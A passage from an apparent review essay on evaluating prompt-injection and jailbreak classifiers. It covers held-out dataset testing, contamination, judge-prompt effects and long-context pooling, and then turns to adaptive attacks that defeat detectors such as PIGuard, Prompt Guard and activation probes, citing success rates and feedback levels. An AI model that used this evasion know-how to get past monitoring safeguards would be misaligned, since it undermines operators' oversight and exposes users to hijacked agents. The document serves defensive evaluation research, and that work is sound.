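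In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) measured how much testing on prompts similar to the training data can overstate a small text classifier's accuracy. The classifier correctly labelled every prompt in a randomly held-out tenth of the training data, but 70.1% of those prompts had the same first 50 characters as a training prompt. Akhi then tested the same design on new documents and new attack lines, including three kinds of attack absent from training: encoded instructions, instructions split into pieces, and instructions in other languages. Accuracy fell to 75.5%, where flagging everything would have scored 66.0%. The classifier still caught every indirect injection, a type it had trained on, but only 18.2% of the encoded attacks.

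### Leaving one dataset out

Leave-one-dataset-out testing makes sure that the classifier has never seen the source of its test data. It works like this:

1. Collect K labelled datasets from different sources.
2. Set one of them, Dᵢ, aside and train a classifier on all the others.
3. Use that classifier to score every text in Dᵢ.
4. Put Dᵢ back, set the next dataset aside and train again from scratch, until each dataset has had its turn.
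5. Report the result for each dataset, or pool all the scores and compute a single AUROC.

The result for dataset i is Metric(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ), where f₋ᵢ is the classifier trained without Dᵢ. This requires K rounds of training, one for each dataset, which takes very little compute for a linear probe but a lot for a guard model with billions of weights.

Researchers in other areas of machine learning had already used this method. Fomin, who works for the security vendor Zenity, applied it to linear probes on 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them hostile. Two of the datasets used the same password game, so Fomin merged them and held out each of the resulting 17 for testing in turn. For comparison, Fomin ran ordinary cross-validation, which shuffles the data from all the datasets together, trains on four fifths and tests on the remaining fifth, and repeats this five times with a different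 test fifth each time.

| Main model the probe reads | AUROC, ordinary cross-validation | AUROC, dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin gives the gaps as 8.0 to 16.5 points, although the rounded figures for the smallest model differ by 16.9. A drop from 0.996 to 0.912 means that the probe ranks 8.8% of hostile-harmless pairs in the wrong order, up from 0.4%, a 22-fold increase. All four models look equally good on the ordinary test in the first column, so an operator choosing from that column could easily have picked the worst.

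The pooled AUROC of 0.912 could be too low or too high. Pooling compares scores from 17 separately trained probes, whose scales may differ, and that alone can lower the AUROC. But 10.5% of the prompts, all harmless, have exact copies in another dataset, so a held-out harmless dataset was not always entirely new to the probe. Fomin expects that removing the copies would widen the gap.

### Uneven losses

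Six of the datasets come with an official test portion, which lets Fomin compare a probe that trained on the dataset with one that did not. These are accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Dataset | Dataset in training | Dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (jailbreaks and injections, half harmless) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks, 60% harmless) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
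| Enron (office emails, all harmless) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset (injections, mostly harmless) | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard (injections, mostly harmless) | 97.9% | 96.7% |

Every Enron email is harmless, so all the errors in that row are false alarms. A probe trained on other Enron emails flagged 0.8% of them, while a probe trained without any flagged 17.4%, or about one in six, a rate few offices would accept. Performance on SafeGuard barely dropped when it was left out of training.

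The type of attack is a poor guide to how well the probe will detect a dataset. The probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench, though both consist of harmful requests. On InjecAgent, a set of attacks hidden in the replies that an agent gets from its tools, detection varied with the main model. The probe caught 98.9% of these attacks with Llama-3.1-8B and none with Qwen-3.5-2B, though its cross-validation results were nearly perfect with both models.

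Using a larger model did not solve the problem. A probe on a middle layer of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 caught only 28.7% of InjecAgent. The choice of which token to read also mattered. On LLMail, a set of injections in emails, the Llama-3.1-8B probe caught 71.4% when it read the last token of the user's message and 29.1% when it read a token four places later.

More varied training data helps, up to a point. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained each probe on only one hostile dataset and one harmless one. With Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was above 99% on familiar data, but on AdvBench the probe caught only 41.7% or 15.2% of the requests, depending on the hostile dataset used in training. Fomin's probe for the same model, trained on 16 datasets, caught 90.8%.

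Much of that improvement probably came from HarmBench, the dataset most similar to AdvBench. When Fomin held out both, accuracy across the two fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Holding out all the jailbreak datasets at once, or all the indirect injections, lowered accuracy by only a further 1.0 and 0.7 points respectively. So training on the other jailbreak datasets had done very little to help the probe classify the held-out one.

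Detectors do much better on some held-out tests. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports that *AdvGuard*, a detector for attempts to extract system prompts, caught 99.98% of attacks from families absent from its training, with no false alarms. But the harmless prompts for training and testing came from one shared pool, so a detector could do well by recognising the pool and flagging everything else. Extraction attempts may also be easy to spot, since all four families in the test have the same goal.

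### Released guards on unfamiliar inputs

Fomin also compared the probe with released guards, setting the probe's threshold to match each guard's false-positive rate. The table shows detection rates, with the probe still tested only on held-out datasets.

| Classifier | False positives | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections | Extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4% | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100.0% |
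| Probe | 0.4% | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 11.5% |
| Llama Guard | 3.0% | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 15.2% |
| Probe | 3.0% | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 54.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 4.4% | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% | 31.8% |
| Probe | 4.4% | 67.0% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 63.4% |

At matched false-positive rates, the probe caught more indirect injections than Llama Guard and the judge, but Prompt Guard 2 caught nearly twice as many as the probe. This contradicts Fomin's claim that probes lead all three. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, the probe was ahead only on plain harmful requests. The comparison may be a little unfair to the probe, because Meta could have trained its guards on some of these public datasets.

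If classifiers depend so much on familiar data, a good score on one benchmark may say little about the next. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, checked this with fifteen released detectors. One benchmark, BIPIA, hides injections in emails, tables and answers to coding questions. The other two, AgentDojo and τ-bench, simulate the tool replies that an AI agent receives. For each benchmark, Liu set every detector's threshold to give 1% false positives. Five of the fifteen show the pattern:

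| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |

Liu measured how well the rankings from different benchmarks agreed, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Agreement was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, and only 0.28 even between the two agent benchmarks. At a 1% false positive rate, Prompt Guard 2 caught 1.2% of attacks in the collection that Lan and colleagues used, compared with 10.4%, 57.9% and 69.4% in other tests. ProtectAI v2, another released detector, had the highest accuracy in Akhi's comparison, 93.6%, but caught 0.5% of the AgentDojo attacks, the lowest rate in Liu's study.

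False alarms were more predictable between the two agent benchmarks, where the agreement was 0.67, but they could not be predicted from ordinary prose. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless tool replies and 66.9% of τ-bench's. PIGuard gave its highest possible score, 1.00, to a message confirming a password update. An operator can measure the false alarm rate before launch, because an agent's harmless tool replies are easy to collect.

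### How a judge's instructions change its verdicts

A prompted judge has no training set of its own to overfit, but its results depend on what the operator asks it. The four wordings that Fomin tried with Llama-3.1-8B, each on about 10,000 prompts, gave these results:

| Instructions | Indirect injections caught | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Basic request for a verdict | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Mentions indirect injection by name | 23.5% | 0.5% |
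| Includes three worked examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Tells the model it is a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

The last version of the prompt mostly made the judge flag inputs indiscriminately, including 40.6% of the harmless questions in OpenOrca, a general collection. But better wording can help, since the second version caught more injections than the first and had fewer false positives. A fifth version asked the model to reason step by step and produced no usable verdicts because the reasoning exceeded the length limit. The probe caught 68.2% of the same injections with 3.4% false positives.

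Rewording the instructions to the Gemini judges that Kramár and colleagues tested had about the same effect as moving a threshold. The results for their nine prompts fell roughly along a line, with fewer missed attacks accompanied by more false alarms.

The judge's instructions also determine which attacks it screens for. Liu asked a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model whether a tool reply was trying to make the assistant do something the user had not requested. On BIPIA, the model caught 61% to 69% of the attacks on code, but 1% of the injections that only altered how the assistant answered the user's question. Liu tried only one wording of the question, so some of the misses may be due to the wording rather than the model.

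Fine-tuned guards can also be sensitive to the instruction template. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested five of them under seven templates. Accuracy for Qwen3Guard-8B stayed between 85.8% and 86.8%. For Google's ShieldGemma-2B it ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, and the model's own template did not give the highest accuracy.

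### Attempts to close the gap

Fomin tried seven standard methods for making a classifier ignore where its data came from. Two gave more weight to examples from small datasets, one balanced the categories of attack, and one balanced hostile and harmless examples. None of these four improved the held-out results. Another method trains a second network to predict the source dataset and penalises the classifier when the prediction is correct. It gained 0.4 points, but the results for individual datasets varied widely between runs. Deleting features that seemed specific to one dataset worked best, gaining 0.7 points on Gemma.

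In Fomin's most informative failure, removing the 16 directions in the activations that best revealed the source dataset lowered overall accuracy by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing. Detection rose by 21.4 points on LLMail but fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent. The activations probably do not store the source dataset and the degree of hostility separately, so erasing one damages the other. Fomin did not tune every method exhaustively, so some version may still work.

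Adding examples of the missing attack to the training set works much better, if the developer has any. When Akhi added 24 encoded and split-up attacks, accuracy on the test of those attacks rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. Neither a larger training set nor a larger model had a comparable effect. The new examples came from the same generator as the test, which surely helped. Even so, developers may need very few samples to cover a kind of attack once they know about it, though the difficulty remains for kinds they don't know about.

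### Short hostile passages in long texts

Developers can foresee that a classifier will receive inputs longer than those it was trained on. Kramár and colleagues trained their Gemini probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using only short prompts. They then hid similar requests in prompts full of code, up to about a million tokens long. A probe scores every token, and the problem was combining so many scores into one.

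The simplest way is to take the mean:

f = (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ

Here n is the number of tokens, xⱼ is the list of activations at token j, and w is the learned list of weights. Suppose a hostile passage has 20 tokens scoring +5 each, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags any text with a mean score above zero. In a text of 100 tokens, the mean is (100 − 80)/100 = 0.2, so the probe flags it. In a text of 900,000 tokens, the mean is about −0.9999, almost the same as a harmless text's score of −1, so the probe does not flag it.

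An attention probe learns which tokens deserve more weight:

f = Σₕ [ Σⱼ exp(qₕ·yⱼ)(vₕ·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(qₕ·yⱼ) ]

First, a small network turns each xⱼ into a shorter list, yⱼ. The learned list vₕ then gives the token a score, and qₕ determines how much that score counts. The outer sum runs over several heads, each with its own q and v. In the example, suppose there is one head and it gives each hostile token 148 times the weight of an ordinary one. The 20 hostile tokens then have 97% of the total weight in the 100-token text. In the 900,000-token text they have only 0.3%, because there are so many ordinary tokens, and the pooled score is about −0.98.

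The probe that the team selected looks at ten tokens at a time. For one head, with aⱼ = exp(q·yⱼ) as the weight and vⱼ = v·yⱼ as the score, it computes an average for the window ending at each token t, then takes the highest:

f = maxₜ [ Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ / Σⱼ aⱼ ], with j running from t − 9 to t

Some windows lie entirely within the hostile passage and average +5, however long the rest of the text is. The probe flags both texts.

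The team's results match the example well. The table gives the percentage of attacks missed.

| Classifier | Long texts | Short prompts | Conversations | Known jailbreaks | Attacks rewritten by a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1 | 13.7 | 63.3 | 70.5 | 47.6 |
| Attention probe | 87.9 | 10.0 | 35.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 |
| Selected probe, rolling windows | 3.0 | 8.6 | 26.3 | 2.4 | 42.5 |
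| Attention probe trained on long texts too | 1.3 | 9.4 | 29.3 | 3.3 | 35.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 6.1 | 8.6 | 13.5 | 8.7 | 20.7 |

To avoid leakage, the researchers removed 1,711 of the 2,147 long attack prompts because they contained requests that also appeared in the training data.

Training on long texts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations for a million tokens do not fit in the processors' memory. The rolling windows gave most of the benefit with training on short texts alone. Length can also impair a general model's detection, as the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 55.4% of the long attacks.

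Taking a maximum makes false positives more likely, since a million-token text offers about a million chances for a harmless stretch to score high by accident. The selected probe flagged 1.2% of long harmless texts, while plain attention flagged none. Two related designs that took the single highest-scoring token, without averaging over a window, flagged 44% and 82%.

The best pooling method also depends on text length. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports that, on texts of at most 512 tokens, a probe that read only the last token had an average AUROC of 0.952, compared with 0.885 for taking the maximum over tokens and 0.853 for taking the mean. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a newer probe that updates a running memory of 128 numbers at each token, in conversations of up to about 221,000 tokens, instead of using a chosen window.

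Better pooling barely helped on the attacks in the table's last column, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. The selected probe missed 42.5% of them, only slightly fewer than the plain mean did. It also missed a quarter of the attacks that built up over several turns. It missed only 2.4% of known jailbreaks, and no classifier with a reasonable false-alarm rate missed fewer, but these are published tricks that anyone can apply. Attackers who adapt to the particular filter they face are an even harder test.

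### Guards on newly written prompts

Researchers can hold a public dataset out of their own training, but they can't hold it out of someone else's. The developers of a released guard may have trained it on the very prompts that others later use to test it, a problem known as contamination. To get round this, Young wrote 145 new prompts and compared ten released guards' accuracy on them with their accuracy on 1,300 prompts from public collections. These are six of the ten:

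| Guard | Public prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% |

Qwen3Guard's score fell the most, from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Two diagrams in Young's paper instead show a fall from 91% to 24%, which seems to combine Qwen3Guard's score on the public prompts with Nemotron's on the new ones. There were only 145 new prompts, so the scores on them are uncertain by about eight percentage points either way.

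Part of the drop comes from the mix of prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with ten of the 145 new ones. A guard that let every prompt through would therefore score 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones, a fall of 31 points due to the mix alone.

Young's totals allow a fairer comparison, using hostile prompts alone. LlamaGuard-3-8B caught about 21% or 22% of the public ones and between 19% and 27% of the new ones, so its detection hardly changed. Qwen3Guard's detection did fall, from about 90% of the public ones to between 29% and 36% of the new ones.

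Young suggests contamination as a possible cause but says that the data can't prove it. The new prompts also differ from the public ones, most of which ask openly for something harmful, while many of Young's are mild or ambiguous. In one, a customer mentions a bereavement while asking for a late refund. A group of ten "boundary cases" includes a question about which household chemicals people should never mix. Across all the guards, 88% of the verdicts on that group counted as missed attacks, but plenty of operators would want a guard to let the chemicals question through. Young's two annotators agreed closely on the labels, but they may have been applying a stricter policy than the guards' developers intended.

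Liu could test the effect of contamination more directly on PIGuard because its developers publish its training data, which include 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. PIGuard caught 97.9% of BIPIA attacks when the test included attack strings from its training data and 95.1% when Liu used only strings it had never seen, so memorizing exact strings added about three points. PIGuard depended much more on the familiar form of the inputs, an email or table with an instruction planted in it. It caught only 2.1% of attacks in AgentDojo's tool replies.

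A second comparison supports the same conclusion. PIGuard's training data also contain 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short standalone prompts. Inside tool replies, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of those it had not. Only nine attacks were new to it, too few to interpret the small difference, but a large advantage from training on the attacks would probably have been visible.

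If Qwen3Guard resembles PIGuard in this respect, its drop in performance is due more to unfamiliar and milder prompts than to memorised ones. Confirming that would require an audit of its training data, and only two of the fifteen detectors in Liu's study, PIGuard and Horizon-Labs, had enough published data to audit.

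## Tests by attackers who adapt

Testing a classifier on a dataset held out from training measures how well it detects unfamiliar attacks, but nobody wrote those attacks to evade that classifier. An adaptive attacker changes their inputs in response to the specific defence and keeps whatever gets through. Fomin calls the two kinds of test complementary, since a classifier can do well on unfamiliar data and still be easy to evade deliberately.

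### Why a low miss rate does not stop a search

Suppose a classifier misses 0.1% of attacks. An operator who tests it on 10,000 attacks will see about ten get through, but an attacker needs only one. Someone who picked attacks at random from the same pool would have a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) and a 95% chance in 3,000. An attacker who learns from the refusals should succeed sooner. Once they find an input that works, they can reuse or share it, and the classifier will miss it every time.

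The operator and the attacker care about different quantities:

average miss rate = P(x passes), for x drawn at random from D

success under attack = 1 if any x in A passes and works, otherwise 0

D is the pool that the test attacks came from, and A is the set of inputs that the attacker can find. An input "works" if the main model then does what the attacker wants. A random sample gives a good estimate of the average, but it can easily miss the one exception that an attacker will find. The 3/n bound covers only the average over D, whereas an adaptive attacker chooses inputs based on what the classifier has already blocked.

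*AttriGuard* (2026), a paper on defending AI agents, shows how far wrong the bound can then be. The researchers tested MELON, a detector that runs the agent twice and compares its actions, against ready-made injections in 61 scenarios from AgentDojo. None succeeded, so by the 3/n rule the true success rate should be below about 5%. They then gave an automated attacker up to 200 tries at each of the 61 scenarios, and it succeeded in 82% of them.

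The bound still holds for ready-made injections. It can also cover adaptive attacks if each trial is a whole search instead of a single prompt. In that case it applies only to that search method, and a stronger attacker may succeed more often.

For decades, people who filter spam and malware have faced attackers who adapt. According to *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), companies often deploy malware detectors assuming that a motivated attacker can fool them, and use them where attackers have little incentive to try. There are also theoretical grounds for pessimism. In the idealised setting of *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018), where inputs are random strings of bits, changing about 3% of a 10,000-bit string is enough to raise a classifier's error from 1% to 99%.

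### What the attacker can see

An attacker's chances depend partly on how much they can learn about the defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish three levels of access to a model, which apply equally well to a classifier:

- With full access, the attacker has the weights and can calculate how a change to the input would affect the score.
- With access to scores, the attacker can submit inputs and see a number for each one, but not the weights.
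- With access to decisions only, the attacker sees the final result, such as an answer or a refusal.

Scores are more useful to an attacker than decisions because they show which inputs almost got through. How much access an attacker realistically has depends on the product. Anyone can download Prompt Guard 2, so an attacker who knows that an operator uses it has full access to the filter. A customer of a closed service usually sees only whether the service answered.

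Security testers normally assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a principle that goes back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. Otherwise a defence could pass the test only because the attacker didn't understand it, and real attackers may learn how it works. Nasr and colleagues also assume that the attacker has plenty of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence can be broken at all, not how efficiently.

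Detectors have done very badly against attackers with full access. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, tested Attention Tracker, which looks for signs that a model's attention has moved from its real instructions to an injected one. Its AUROC was 1.00 on both benchmarks. On one, it missed no ordinary injections but between 66% and 96% of those optimised against it, depending on how much of the text the optimiser could change. On the other, it missed 69% of ordinary injections and all of the optimised ones. These tests used only 50 and 25 examples and a small main model, but the effect is far too large to be chance. Every input that evaded the detector also made the main model carry out the injected task.

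Other detectors that read a model's internals have failed in the same way. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), which introduced MTK, reports that attackers with full knowledge reduce earlier detectors' detection rates to near zero. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, trained a linear probe that separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.93. The probe blocked none of an informed attacker's prompts, because the attack moved their scores into the range of harmless ones.

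### Twelve defences and a competition

Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations ran the broadest adaptive evaluation so far. They attacked 12 published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The defences included special instructions to the main model, retrained models and four stand-alone detectors: Meta's Prompt Guard, Google's Model Armor, PIGuard and a detector from Protect AI.

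They tested the detectors in 80 AgentDojo scenarios. An automated attacker had up to 800 tries at each scenario and received the detector's score and decision after every try. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the main model:

| Detector | Success of a ready-made attack | Success of adaptive search | Median tries, where the search succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
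| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

According to the paper's text, attacks beat the first three detectors more than 90% of the time, but its own table gives 90% for two of them. The comparison with no detector is more informative. Prompt Guard stopped the attack in 6% of the scenarios where it would otherwise have succeeded, and PIGuard did so in 29%. The detectors also slowed the search for a successful attack, but only from about a dozen tries to a few dozen.

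Although PIGuard resisted attacks, it also roughly halved the number of users' tasks the agent completed. This fits Liu's finding that detectors often flag the harmless tool replies in this benchmark. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would remain resistant if it were tuned to an acceptable false-positive rate. Many of the successful injections read like routine office business, so a threshold strict enough to catch them would presumably flag a lot of real office business too.

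The choice of main model mattered about as much as the choice of detector. With GPT-5 Mini and no detector, the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. Adding PIGuard reduced this to 49% and Model Armor to 56%, while Prompt Guard left it at 75%. With Protect AI's detector it was 81%, though the detector is very unlikely to have helped the attacker. The researchers excluded some scenarios from that 81% figure, and they report that the search varied a lot between runs, so small differences probably mean little.

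The team also ran a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Both people and the automated search attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each of these, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison overstates how well individuals did, because it sets one run of the search against the combined efforts of up to several hundred competitors. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

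Most individual submissions failed. In the scenario that used the larger Prompt Guard 2, between 1.0% and 23.8% succeeded, depending on the main model. At 1% per try, 69 independent tries give an attacker an even chance of succeeding at least once. For five of the six main models, submissions succeeded more often with the filter than without it. The most likely explanation is that different people attempted the two versions, or that attackers had more practice by the time they faced the filter.

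A larger competition gave a similar result for models without any special detector. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from CAISI, the AI centre at NIST, describes more than 250,000 attempts by over 400 people to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. The competitors hijacked every model at least once, but they succeeded far more often against some models than others. A test that recorded only whether anyone had succeeded would have rated all 13 the same.

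Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth having, because they are easy to deploy and block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Their results support this better for some detectors than for others. PIGuard cut the success of the ready-made attack from 30% to zero, whereas Prompt Guard cut it only to 26%. Kramár and colleagues take a similar view of their Gemini probes, which Google deployed even though they write that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

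### Whether these tests are too harsh

One objection is that real attackers seldom get this much feedback. Someone who plants an instruction in an email doesn't normally see a detector's score. The objection is fair for the Model Armor result, because Model Armor is proprietary, but weaker for detectors that anyone can download and query privately. The competitors had no scores either, and nobody told them that a defence might be present, yet they beat every challenge. However, they watched the agent's reasoning and actions live, which an outsider usually can't do.

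Attackers can make up for poor feedback by practising elsewhere. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, testers developed new attacks on one set of tasks in a simulated workplace and tried them on another set. The success rate against Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 11% with the best existing attack to 81% with the new ones. The new attacks also worked in three simulated environments that the testers had not used to develop them. The model is now two years old and no separate classifier screened its inputs, so the figures are weak evidence about current products. They still show that an attacker may not need to practise on the real target.

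The attackers' large budgets are also open to criticism. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (2025), a position paper from Scale Labs, argues that researchers should test whole products against realistic attackers, partly because a deployed service can detect and ban malicious users. An account that triggers the filter dozens of times in an hour is easy to notice, and the automated search needed about that many tries. Banning is less useful against indirect injection, because the attacker may not have an account and can try again by sending another email.

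*Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, treats the effort needed to evade a safeguard as something to measure. Nasr and colleagues deliberately did not study this effort, so their evaluation gives strong evidence that these detectors can be beaten but only rough evidence of how much effort that takes.

They also tested most defences one at a time, although companies often combine several. They report that their attacks still got past combined detectors. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured combinations more carefully, using seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an old and weakly protected model. Wherever their data allowed a clear comparison, estimates based on testing each safeguard alone overstated the combination's strength. The same method predicted that the combination would refuse 60% of harmless test prompts, but it refused 83%. So testing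 defences one at a time doesn't necessarily understate how well they work together.

A high attack success rate doesn't necessarily mean serious harm, because benchmarks count an attack as successful when it reaches a set goal, and some of the goals are trivial. CAISI looked at five injected tasks with an average success rate of 57%. One was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and another was to steal the user's largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. CAISI recommends reporting each task separately, since the average doesn't show which ones succeeded. In this case the average was not very misleading about the danger, because the task of downloading and running a malicious script had a high success rate.

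Some requests that tests treat as harmful are harmless. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined ten requests that an earlier study had used to represent political activity forbidden by OpenAI. Complying with one would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. A classifier that let those two through would have been right, but the test would have counted this as a failure.

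### What a convincing evaluation reports

An adaptive test can show that a defence is broken but can't prove that it is sound, so when the attacks fail, readers need to know how hard the attackers tried. A useful report states who or what the attackers were, what they knew, what feedback they received, how many tries they had, what counted as success and how often the defence blocked harmless inputs.

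*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a study of detectors that read a model's internals, states exactly what the attackers knew. The researchers replaced failed injections with stronger versions adapted to the main model's behaviour, but the attackers saw neither the detector's scores nor examples of harmless inputs. Because the attackers weren't trying to evade the detector, its results are likely to be better than they would be against someone who was.

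The number of tries an attacker gets can change a result completely. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a paper that reported a success rate of 89% for a new jailbreaking method and 31% for an older one. The new method had 392 tries at each request and needed only one success, while the older one was judged on a single response. A method that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries. CAISI found a smaller effect when it repeated each of its five tasks 25 times, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

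Someone also has to decide which attacks succeeded, and researchers usually leave this to another model. If the true success rate is α, the grader reports on average

measured rate = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that it recognises and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the grader is right about 80% of the replies from both. It can still report 60% for one and 46% for the other. This happens if it recognises 90% of successes and miscounts 30% of failures on one system, and the corresponding shares on the other are 76% and 16%. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand because automatic graders are themselves easy to fool.

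A report of how many attacks a classifier misses should also give its error rate on harmless inputs at the same threshold. On one of Jia and colleagues' benchmarks, the original Prompt Guard missed no attacks and had an AUROC of 0.92, but it flagged 89% of the harmless inputs. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a protocol that also measures how much useful work the system still completes and how much the defence slows it down. The protocol is for defences that check an agent's actions, but these measures could also be used for classifiers that screen inputs.

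One sign of a botched evaluation is that a defence looks stronger against a better-informed attacker. Such an attacker can always ignore the extra knowledge, so the attack's search probably got stuck. *Motivating the Rules of the Game* found this pattern in several papers on defending image classifiers.

UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* also says that developers should state in advance what the safeguard must prevent and which attackers they have in mind, involve third parties in gathering or reviewing the evidence, and repeat the assessment as new jailbreaks appear. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that fixed collections of attacks are still useful because they let researchers compare defences on identical inputs.

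Some evaluations from 2026 come close to this standard. *AttriGuard* reports nearly everything on the list. Its automated attacker had a description of each defence and received feedback on what the defence had blocked. The table shows attack success with Gemini 2.5 Flash in the 61 scenarios, and the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed when nobody was attacking it:

| Defence | Ready-made attack | Up to 200 tries | Up to 500 tries | Ordinary tasks completed |
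|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 4.9% | 52.5% | 57.4% | 34.8% |
| PromptArmor | 0% | 29.5% | 31.1% | 54.3% |
| MELON | 0% | 82.0% | 90.2% | 54.3% |
| AttriGuard | 0% | 6.6% | 6.6% | 67.4% |

With no defence, the agent completed 57.6% of the ordinary tasks. PromptArmor, which uses a general model to find and remove injected instructions, did much better than PIGuard on every measure here. AttriGuard checks whether the agent would still take an action after the outside text has been rewritten to sound less like an instruction, so it isn't an input classifier. The researchers who built AttriGuard also ran the test, which is a reason for some caution, and they attacked a stricter setting than the one behind the 67.4%. But they also checked their result with a larger budget, and they explain the four attacks that succeeded. All four got the agent to visit a website, which it could reasonably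 have done as part of the user's task.

Nasr and colleagues had already beaten PIGuard in 71% of scenarios, with up to 800 tries and a different Gemini model. The AttriGuard researchers' result on PIGuard is useful because it comes from a separate team. It confirms that PIGuard is weak against this kind of attack, but it is not evidence about other kinds, because the researchers adapted their attacker from Nasr and colleagues' automated search.

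Alotaibi and Ahmed also report most of the list. Their attackers knew which safeguard they faced. The researchers set the thresholds to flag 1% of 805 ordinary instructions, ran each attack three times and measured refusals of harmless prompts. The best of their seven safeguards, a guard model with 8 billion weights, cut attack success from 74% to 3%. But when the attacker was a language model that rewrote its own prompts, 19% of attacks got through, even with a thirtieth of the search budget.

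## Layered classifiers in production

Most of the detectors in these adaptive tests worked alone. Companies that run large chatbots usually combine several filters, and the best-documented combination is Anthropic's. Its constitutional classifiers are trained on data produced from a written list of rules, and they screen conversations with Claude models for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic has redesigned the system three times since 2025 and has paid people to attack each version.

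### The 2025 design

The first version paired an input classifier with an output classifier, which read the reply while the main model was still writing it. After each token, the output classifier estimated how likely the finished reply was to be harmful, and the software cut the reply off if the estimate passed the threshold. Sharma and colleagues also trained the input classifier to block prompts that asked for a reply in code, since the output classifier might not be able to interpret such a reply.

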